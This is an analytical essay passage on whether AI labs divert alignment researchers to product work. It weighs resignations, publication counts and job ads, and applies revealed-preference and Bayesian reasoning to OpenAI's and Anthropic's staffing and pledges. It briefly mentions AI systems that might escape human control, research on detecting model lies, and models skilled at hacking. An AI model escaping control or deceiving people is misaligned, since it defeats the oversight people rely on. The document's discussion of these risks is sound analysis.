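The best-known count of alignment staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who told the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 were left. He did not think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company moved towards products.

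Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April, before many of these departures, so he did not see those from inside. But he still had friends working on safety there, and a well-connected former colleague could easily keep track of such a small group. The group's membership is less clear. The Superalignment team alone had roughly 25 members, so it probably made up most of the 30. The count leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing models.

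Headcount also measures attrition from the company and shows little about the work of those who stay. Suppose the 30 each spent 30 hours a week on alignment research, or 900 hours in total. If the remaining 16 kept to their research, the total would fall to 480 hours, and if other duties then took half their time, it would fall to 240. The headcount is 16 in both cases, but only in the second have other duties displaced research. According to Kokotajlo, some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, which is closer to the first case.

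More recent figures cover single teams, such as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and OpenAI's Model Behavior team. Adding them up would be misleading because the teams do very different jobs. Outsiders would need a company to report the same staff categories every year, and how many people moved between them, to track displacement through staff numbers.

### Why resignations are weak evidence

Resignations are much easier to count than reassignments, and people often count them instead. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 illustrates the difficulty with this. Sharma had joined in August 2023 and led the safeguards research team. On his last day, he posted a long letter to colleagues on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He wrote that "the world is in peril", and that the danger came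 from "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as from AI and biological weapons. He wanted work that better reflected his values.

Business Today (2026) called the letter cryptic and deeply philosophical, noted its references to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford, and set it beside Anthropic's growth into a major business. The letter is good evidence of how Sharma saw the world in early 2026, but it doesn't show how his team divided its time or whether the division had changed since he arrived, so it can't establish that commercial work had crowded out the team's research. Someone might leave for the sake of their values because the company had changed their job, because they had come to disagree with its aims, or because they no longer thought AI research was the best use of their life.

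Even a complete list of departures would not show how common reassignment is. Suppose three invented companies each have 100 safety researchers. The first reassigns 20 of them, and 18 people resign, including 6 of those reassigned. The second reassigns nobody, but 18 people leave for better offers. The third reassigns 60 and pays everyone so well that only 10 leave. The first two look identical from outside, and the company with the most reassignment has the fewest resignations. A coming share sale could also reduce resignations by giving unhappy staff a reason to wait.

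The timing of a departure can also suggest a cause without establishing it. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. A safety leader may resign over a merger, or a company may merge the teams because the leader has decided to leave.

Publicity makes some departures seem far more important than others. According to Fortune (2026), Sharma's resignation post had roughly 1 million views in its first 48 hours, and Leike's in 2024 had 6.1 million. Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026, passed 100 million within days, although Fortune considered Leike's post nearly identical to it. People who judge how common a problem is by how often they hear about it would have become much more worried that September, whatever was happening inside the companies.

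### Published research

Publication records are the largest source of data. They cover years of work at several companies, and anyone can check the counts. The simplest method is to count what the companies post on their websites. OpenAI's blog had 59 research posts from 2016 to 2025, Anthropic's had 86 from 2021 to 2025, and Google DeepMind's index listed 233 papers from 2023 onwards. When a language model sorts these by title, the share classed as safety falls steadily at Anthropic, rises at OpenAI and rises slightly at DeepMind.

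The count showing Anthropic's decline is incomplete because it leaves out the company's separate alignment blog. At least 15 items appeared only there, including work on detecting lies and on how models pass on hidden traits through training data. If half of the 86 posts on the main site were about safety, adding these 15 would raise the share from 50 to 57 percent. Anthropic may also have put more product-related research on its main site as its coding tools became popular, which would lower safety's share even if the safety researchers wrote as much as before.

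DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, which makes its safety share look small. All three companies withhold most of their research on making leading models more capable, which makes every safety share look too large. The companies' margins of error also overlap or nearly overlap, so the figures can't support a ranking.

Academic conferences apply the same standard to everyone who submits a paper. At the three main machine-learning conferences, AI safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible link to the established safety organisations and funders, so it is weak evidence of how safety teams inside companies spend their time. Much of those teams' work also doesn't appear at the conferences. Only 5 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 were mainly about model organisms,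 although Anthropic works in that field.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used company websites and a database of academic papers to collect 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five large AI companies and six American universities, and the team classified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. They divided credit for joint work, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

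On this measure, 16 percent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, and gave less attention to ethics and bias. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation and persuasion. Just six corporate papers covered how AI systems influence people's behaviour, and none of those discussed addiction or users who form relationships with chatbots.

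The companies' published work is concentrated in alignment, but this is weak evidence against the displacement of alignment research, because Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include post-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A researcher who switched from studying deception to making a chatbot more pleasant would stay in the same category. The data are better evidence about ethics research, which has its own category and declined.

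They also left out system cards. If a team wrote ten papers and two system cards one year, then four papers and eight cards the next, the publication record would show six fewer papers but not the six extra cards. That makes it hard to interpret the fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, which was particularly steep at DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind was holding papers back from competitors, and that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Both would reduce the number of papers, but secrecy would leave researchers' time untouched, while a move towards Gemini could take up a lot of it.

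A more direct test would track named people's publications and employment. If someone published three alignment papers a year until 2024 and none since, but still works on the same company's safety team, the reason could be displacement, secret research, management duties or a long project. The method would therefore identify people to interview, not show how common displacement is. It would at least separate those who changed their work from those who left.

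### Job advertisements

Many recent advertisements for safety jobs at AI companies and government institutes are for people who can evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses or prepare for dangerous abilities. Employers are also splitting the general "AI safety" job into specialised ones, such as building software for large-scale tests, preventing misuse, and handling audits and regulation. This impression comes from reading advertisements, not from counting them over several years, and part of the change may only be in job titles.

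Hiring more compliance staff could help or hurt alignment research. If a company recruits ten evaluators, its researchers may no longer have to run the tests before each launch, which would be the separation of jobs that Holmström and Milgrom recommend. But the company might otherwise have spent the money on ten alignment researchers. In that case, research would grow more slowly even though no researcher lost time to other duties.

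Job advertisements also don't show internal reassignments, the moves that matter most here, because a company that fills a compliance job with one of its own researchers doesn't need to advertise it. A sudden drop in advertisements for evaluators could therefore mean that a company has enough of them, or that it has started to use its alignment team instead.

### Claims the evidence can bear

There is good evidence that the pressures behind displacement are common in technology companies. Four separate groups of researchers interviewed ethics staff at many employers, who described similar trouble with deadlines, metrics or the need for a legal or commercial argument. Alignment researchers also face launch schedules and performance reviews, so they probably experience at least some of these pressures.

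The evidence also supports the claim that some safety staff have lost work of the kind they were hired to do. The three complaints about legal compliance in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews are examples. There is good evidence that many alignment researchers left OpenAI in 2024, but much less about how those who stayed have spent their time.

The available records can't show that most alignment researchers now do other work, that the problem has grown since 2023, or that it is worse at OpenAI than at Anthropic. They also can't show that it is rare. A company's safety staff and its output of alignment papers can both grow while research time falls, so growth in either doesn't settle the question.

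A survey of about 100 safety researchers, chosen at random from the large AI companies, would greatly improve the evidence. If they reported how they had spent the past year and the year before, we could estimate the share who had lost most of their research time to within about ten percentage points. Getting them to answer would be hard. Ali and colleagues interviewed at most one in six of the people they contacted, so the companies would probably need to release their staff from confidentiality for the survey.

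## Does reassignment show how much a firm valued safety?

When a company takes researchers off safety work, critics often conclude that it never cared much about safety. They reason as most people do in private life, judging what someone values by what that person will give up for it. Applied to a company, the argument needs five premises:

1. When a company is short of people and computing power, its staffing decisions show how it ranks its aims.
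2. When safety research conflicted with other aims, the company moved the researchers.
3. The company's beliefs about the risk, and the constraints it worked under, had not changed since it set up the team.
4. The researchers' new work does less for safety than their old work did.
5. The company has one stable ranking of its aims.

If all five are true, the company ranked something else above safety research from the start and never valued safety as much as it said. How damning that is depends on what it said. A company that calls safety "important" can make almost any staffing decision without contradicting itself, but critics could hold OpenAI to a specific number because it pledged 20 percent of its compute.

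### What a choice reveals

Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, to explain what people buy without guessing how much satisfaction they get from it. A shopper who buys basket *x* at prices *p* reveals a preference for it over basket *y* if *y* cost no more (*p*·*y* ≤ *p*·*x*). Samuelson added a condition, now called the weak axiom, that the same shopper should never buy *y* when *x* costs no more, because that would mean the shopper has no single stable ranking of the two.

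This condition can help distinguish a change in a company's research from a change in its values. Suppose a company has 60 units of compute a month for alignment experiments and product features. In the first year, an experiment takes one unit and a feature takes two, and the company runs 20 experiments and builds 20 features a month. By the second year, larger models have doubled the compute needed for an experiment, and better tools have halved the compute needed for a feature. The company now runs 10 experiments and builds 40 features a month.

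The company's alignment research has halved, but the same ranking of options can explain its choices in both years. The second year's mix would have required 90 units of compute in the first year, more than the company had then. The company used a third of its compute for experiments in both years.

Now suppose experiments and features take as much compute as before, but the company still cuts its experiments from 20 to 10 and uses the freed compute to build five more features. It had enough compute for either mix in both years, so unless it was indifferent between them, its values or beliefs have changed.

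Reassigning safety researchers shows only that a company valued their safety work less than what it cost at the time. Critics who say that a company "didn't value safety" could mean that it valued safety research little, that it valued the research until it became costly, or that it stopped valuing it. The next table gives invented figures for a research group that costs the company $5 million a year in lost product revenue at first, $50 million when sales are booming, and $5 million again after a new data centre opens.

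| What the research is worth to the company | Year 1: costs $5 million | Year 3: costs $50 million | Year 5: costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million throughout | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| $20 million throughout | Pays | Declines | Pays |
| $20 million at first, $2 million from year 2 | Pays | Declines | Declines |

None of the three companies pays for the research in year 3, so an outsider who looks only at that year can't tell them apart. The company that never cared would probably stand out in year 1 by not paying, unless publicity gave it a reason to pay. If announcing the team wins $4 million worth of goodwill from recruits and officials, the net cost of the research is only $1 million, and a company that values it at $2 million will pay. The other two companies differ only in year 5, when research is cheap again and one of them starts paying for it.

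The number of people moved also matters. A company that moves five of its 50 safety researchers has shown how much it valued having 50 rather than 45. It may still refuse to give up the other 45 under almost any circumstances.

### Where the premises can fail

Staffing decisions reveal little about a company's priorities when it has little choice. If an evaluator has to drop an experiment to finish a report that California requires, the company has chosen to obey the law, as nearly any company would. Its earlier decision not to hire enough people deserves the criticism. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it would be hard for Anthropic to claim that it couldn't afford more staff, although trained evaluators remain scarce at any salary.

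If moving staff away from safety shows that a company ranks safety below other work, as critics argue, then moving staff the other way should show the opposite. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. By this reasoning, the company ranked security above its products that spring. But security also protects trade secrets and prevents embarrassing incidents, so the company may have had several reasons for the move. The same is true when a company moves people away from safety.

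Some reassignments are not the company's choice. If researchers asked to leave a project that had adequate compute, the move shows their preferences, not the company's. A team can also dissolve because its leader resigns and nobody suitable wants the job.

The premise that the firm's beliefs stayed the same is harder to satisfy. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has criticised revealed preference because choices depend on what people believe as well as what they want. Romeo drank poison because he thought Juliet was dead, not because he preferred death to living with her. Similarly, a company might close a safety group because the group's method failed on larger models, or because executives now think the danger is further off. The executives could be wrong and still care about safety as much as before.

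A company also has an interest in believing that a risk is small, so a change of belief that saves it money deserves more suspicion than one that costs it money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September 2026 that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies must also make models more capable at a slower pace. Slowing down would cost Anthropic, the company he runs, money, which makes his change of mind easier to accept as sincere, though a slowdown that bound every company would cost Anthropic much less than one it undertook alone. If a company says it has changed its mind in a way that saves it money, outsiders can reasonably ask for the evidence behind the change.

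Constraints change too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report that found the whole industry backing away from earlier promises, including companies that once broadly prohibited military work. When several companies with different leaders retreat at about the same time, a shared pressure such as competition is a more plausible explanation than each company separately revealing what it valued. But companies that never meant their promises would also drop them together once competition made them hard to keep. The pattern is therefore evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show how much each company was willing to give up to keep its promises.

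Competition also changes what a sacrifice would achieve. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single lab would mostly change which lab led the field. If that is true, a company that cares deeply about safety could still refuse to pause alone, since it would give up its lead without making the world much safer. The argument is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to pause. It would be more persuasive if the company making it had written down in advance which rivals would have to agree to a pause, and on what terms.

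A reassigned researcher may do more or less for safety, depending on the new job. Moving an alignment researcher to a classifier that blocks requests for biological weapons may reduce more harm this year but delay research that might matter more in five years. Such a move shows much more about how executives weigh near dangers against distant ones than about how they weigh safety against profit, unless they next move the researcher to work with no safety purpose.

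The last premise treats a company as one person. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a company is a coalition of people with conflicting goals. They rarely resolve these conflicts, and deal with one goal at a time as each becomes urgent. A safety lead might get their way in March because of a scandal and be overruled in June because of a launch, without anyone at the company changing what they value.

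A group can lack a consistent ranking even when each of its members has one. Suppose three executives vote on where to send a group of researchers, comparing two options at a time. The first ranks alignment research highest, then product work, then compliance. The second ranks product work highest, then compliance, then research. The third ranks compliance highest, then research, then product work. Research then beats product work, product work beats compliance, and compliance beats research, each by two votes to one. The researchers' destination depends on the order of the votes, so an outsider can learn more from it about who set the agenda than about what the company prefers.

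Factions within a company gain and lose power. OpenAI announced Superalignment when Sutskever was on its board, and closed the team six months after he and other directors had failed to remove Altman. The team's strongest supporters may have valued it just as much at the end, but they no longer controlled the budget. Saying that OpenAI "never" valued the research is therefore misleading, and saying that it changed its mind is a little misleading too.

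Gioino (2026) explains in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI's nonprofit also gave up most of its stake in a restructuring, keeping 26 percent, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent. Every mission statement in OpenAI's earlier tax filings had mentioned safety, but the one in its final filing as a nonprofit did not. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, sees the changes as an explicit signal that profit now matters more to OpenAI than the safety of its products. OpenAI says its reason for changing the wording was "to serve the same goal".

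The word's removal is weak evidence of what the company values, since a company that only wanted to look careful could easily have kept it. Ebrahim also argues, more convincingly, that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it. A mention of safety would be of some use even if most executives ignored it, because one faction in the company could quote it against another.

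### The Lawfare argument

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, a May 2024 article on the website Lawfare, the law professor Salib (2024) tried to rule out the innocent explanations for the end of Superalignment. OpenAI had the best models to study and enormous resources, so it was arguably the best place in the world for researchers who feared advanced AI to work. Salib reasoned that Leike and other worried staff would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its support for safety work.

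Salib then considered whether the research had become obsolete, either because OpenAI had worked out how to make any AI system safe or because it had realised that it would never build a dangerous one. In that case, he argued, Sutskever and Leike could have stayed at OpenAI and moved to equally prestigious and well-paid work on making models more capable. Sutskever was the chief scientist, and Leike had helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. They left, so the research was probably not obsolete. If people inside the company merely disagreed about the danger, Salib still thought it was "wildly irresponsible" to disband, after ten months, a team founded to prevent a catastrophe.

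Salib concludes that OpenAI stopped taking safety seriously. He finds it less plausible that the company was "just kidding all along", because companies do not normally advertise by telling customers that their products might kill them. Critics who cite Superalignment as proof that OpenAI never cared are therefore making a stronger claim than Salib does.

Salib's reply about obsolescence is evidence against the idea that the whole field had become pointless, but not against the possibility that one line of research had failed. An alignment researcher whose method fails will usually want to try another, and may not want to make models more capable. Leike went to Anthropic and kept working on alignment. That supports Salib's view that the research still mattered, but it also means that Leike had a good alternative, so he gave up less by leaving OpenAI than the argument assumes.

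Sutskever's departure is even weaker evidence. After the failed attempt to remove Altman, another senior job under him would have been awkward for Sutskever even if the company had doubled its spending on safety.

Salib also left out a disagreement about methods. Executives could believe that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and still think that testing real models would do more to prevent one than Superalignment's research. Altman and Brockman took roughly this position in their reply to Leike. It might have been an excuse, but two researchers' resignations can't show that it was.

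Leike's statements on leaving are better evidence than his departure. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew which requests the company had refused, and the people who later described those refusals to Fortune largely supported him. These accounts make it likely that by 2024 OpenAI's executives valued the team's research less than the money the chips could earn elsewhere. They do not show whether the executives had cared about safety until the chips became so valuable, or had stopped caring for other reasons.

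### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

In November 2026, a public dispute about a whole company centred on the same kind of inference. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI systems that improve themselves while warning that such systems could escape human control, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

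*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' specific charges, including Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Some were safety researchers, but others were accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and presumably signed for reasons other than Anthropic's reduced willingness to stop. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many people independently studied the pause commitments and drew the same conclusion.

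Critics who say Anthropic "weakened" its pledges imply that the pledges once meant something, while those who call them branding suggest that they were mostly for show. Heidy Khlaaf leans towards the second view. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, she called the February change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI, said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety.

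Anthropic responded to Coxon by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, and by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This does not answer the objection, because a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still put winning first.

Amodei has given a more relevant answer, much of it before the statement appeared. In his October exchange with Nathan Calvin, he listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against their use for hacking. In the meantime it gave access to just a few partner organisations, for defensive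 security work. Amodei wrote that the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that rivals sometimes used Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

Giving up months of a lead is the right kind of evidence, because a company that cared little about safety would be less likely to do it. But Amodei chose the nine examples and did not compare them with the times Anthropic decided the other way. Holding back a model that is very good at hacking also protects a company from lawsuits and scandal, so ordinary prudence may explain part of the sacrifice.

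The charge of racing is less useful for judging what Anthropic values. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can push its competitors towards safer practices, and that this works better when it leads the field. For example, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become more interested in it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that believed all this would race, but so would one that wanted only money and power. Critics can still call the strategy reckless, but they would be criticising Anthropic's judgement rather than its values.

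In the essay, published on November 30, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports.

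In February, Anthropic refused to promise that it would pause, and so avoided committing itself in advance to any sacrifice. In November, it paused something and accepted a particular sacrifice. A firm that valued safety up to a limit would do both. So would a firm that valued safety very highly but distrusted fixed rules, or one that wanted to answer its critics with a moderate sacrifice.

It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. If executives expected that, the pause was a much weaker sign of sacrifice than six weeks of lost progress would suggest. Investors may have thought the pause reduced the risk of regulation or lawsuits, or they may have bought for unrelated reasons. The best evidence would be what Anthropic's executives expected to lose when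 they agreed to the delay, which internal forecasts from that month would probably show.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He has not said what would convince him, so nobody can test that promise.

Breaking a safety promise does not show that a company never cared about safety. People who joined Anthropic or defended it because they thought it had bound itself to pause have a legitimate complaint, even if the company had good reasons for dropping the commitment. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with doing things he appreciates "at substantial cost" but still considers its safety culture inadequate. Those two judgments are consistent, and the evidence supports them better than it supports the claim that the company's concern was always an act.

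### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence that points in different directions. It starts from the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company is equally likely to care little or a great deal about safety now. A company that cares little is twice as likely to dissolve a safety team as one that cares a great deal, and five times as likely to break a pledge of resources. If it does dissolve a team, it is half as likely to let the staff keep their projects and budget.

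| Evidence | Calculation | Odds that it cares little | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| It dissolved the team | 1 × 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| It dissolved the team and did not keep its pledge | 1 × 2 × 5 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| It dissolved the team, but the staff kept their projects and budget | 1 × 2 × ½ | 1 to 1 | 50% |

With these numbers, the dissolution matters less than the pledge, and news about the staff's budget can cancel its effect entirely. So it is worth finding out whether OpenAI's Preparedness researchers kept doing the same work in 2026, which the argument over the word "disbanded" does not settle.

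Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which kind of company it is. Among companies that care little about safety, for example, those that break their pledges must be no more likely than the rest to dissolve their teams. This will often be false, because a shortage of compute can cause both. A team without compute produces few results, its leaders resign, and the company closes it.

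Suppose that 50 percent of companies that care little about safety break the pledge, compared with 10 percent of those that care a great deal, and that companies of either kind that break it then dissolve the team 80 percent of the time. The chance of both events is then 40 percent for the first kind and 8 percent for the second, a ratio of 5 rather than 10, and the probability that the company cares little falls from 91 to 83 percent. The dissolution adds no evidence because it was equally likely to follow a broken pledge at either kind of company.

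The starting odds matter too. Someone who first put the chance that the company cared little about safety at 20 percent would raise it to 71 percent on evidence with a ratio of 10. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and ratio and still disagree about how much the company cared.

The calculation is also about what the company values now. Suppose that half of the companies that care little about safety never cared and the other half stopped caring, and that both groups are equally likely to dissolve teams and break pledges. The 91 percent then splits evenly, so there is about a 45 percent chance that the company never cared, even though the evidence is strong enough to make most people confident that it cares little now.

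### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A kept promise is most informative when keeping it meant giving up much more than the company expected. If a company promised its alignment team a share of compute when chips were plentiful, and still delivered it when customers were waiting for capacity, its decision is hard to explain as publicity, especially if it told nobody. Outsiders learn more from a promise that includes a number, a date and a method of counting. Superalignment's pledge had a number, but nobody had told the team how its share would be counted.

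Records of research hours would help most if they covered several years and continued after the pressure eased. A company that valued research until it became costly should restore the hours once it has finished the launch or opened the new data centre, while one that stopped caring will find other uses for the time. If hours were low even when the team was new and compute was cheap, the company probably never valued the research much. The records would also help show whether hours fell because a project failed, since a company that still cared would move most of them to another alignment project and not to the product.

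A delayed release is good evidence that a company valued safety when its safety team asked for the delay and the company expected to lose money by it. OpenAI slowed a model in August 2026 and Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, but neither company has published its safety staff's advice alongside the final decision. The number of requests matters as much as the number of delays. A company that granted three of four requests has treated its safety team very differently from one that granted three of thirty, though both could announce three delays. Even a complete record would miss the requests that staff never made, because people who expect a refusal eventually stop asking.
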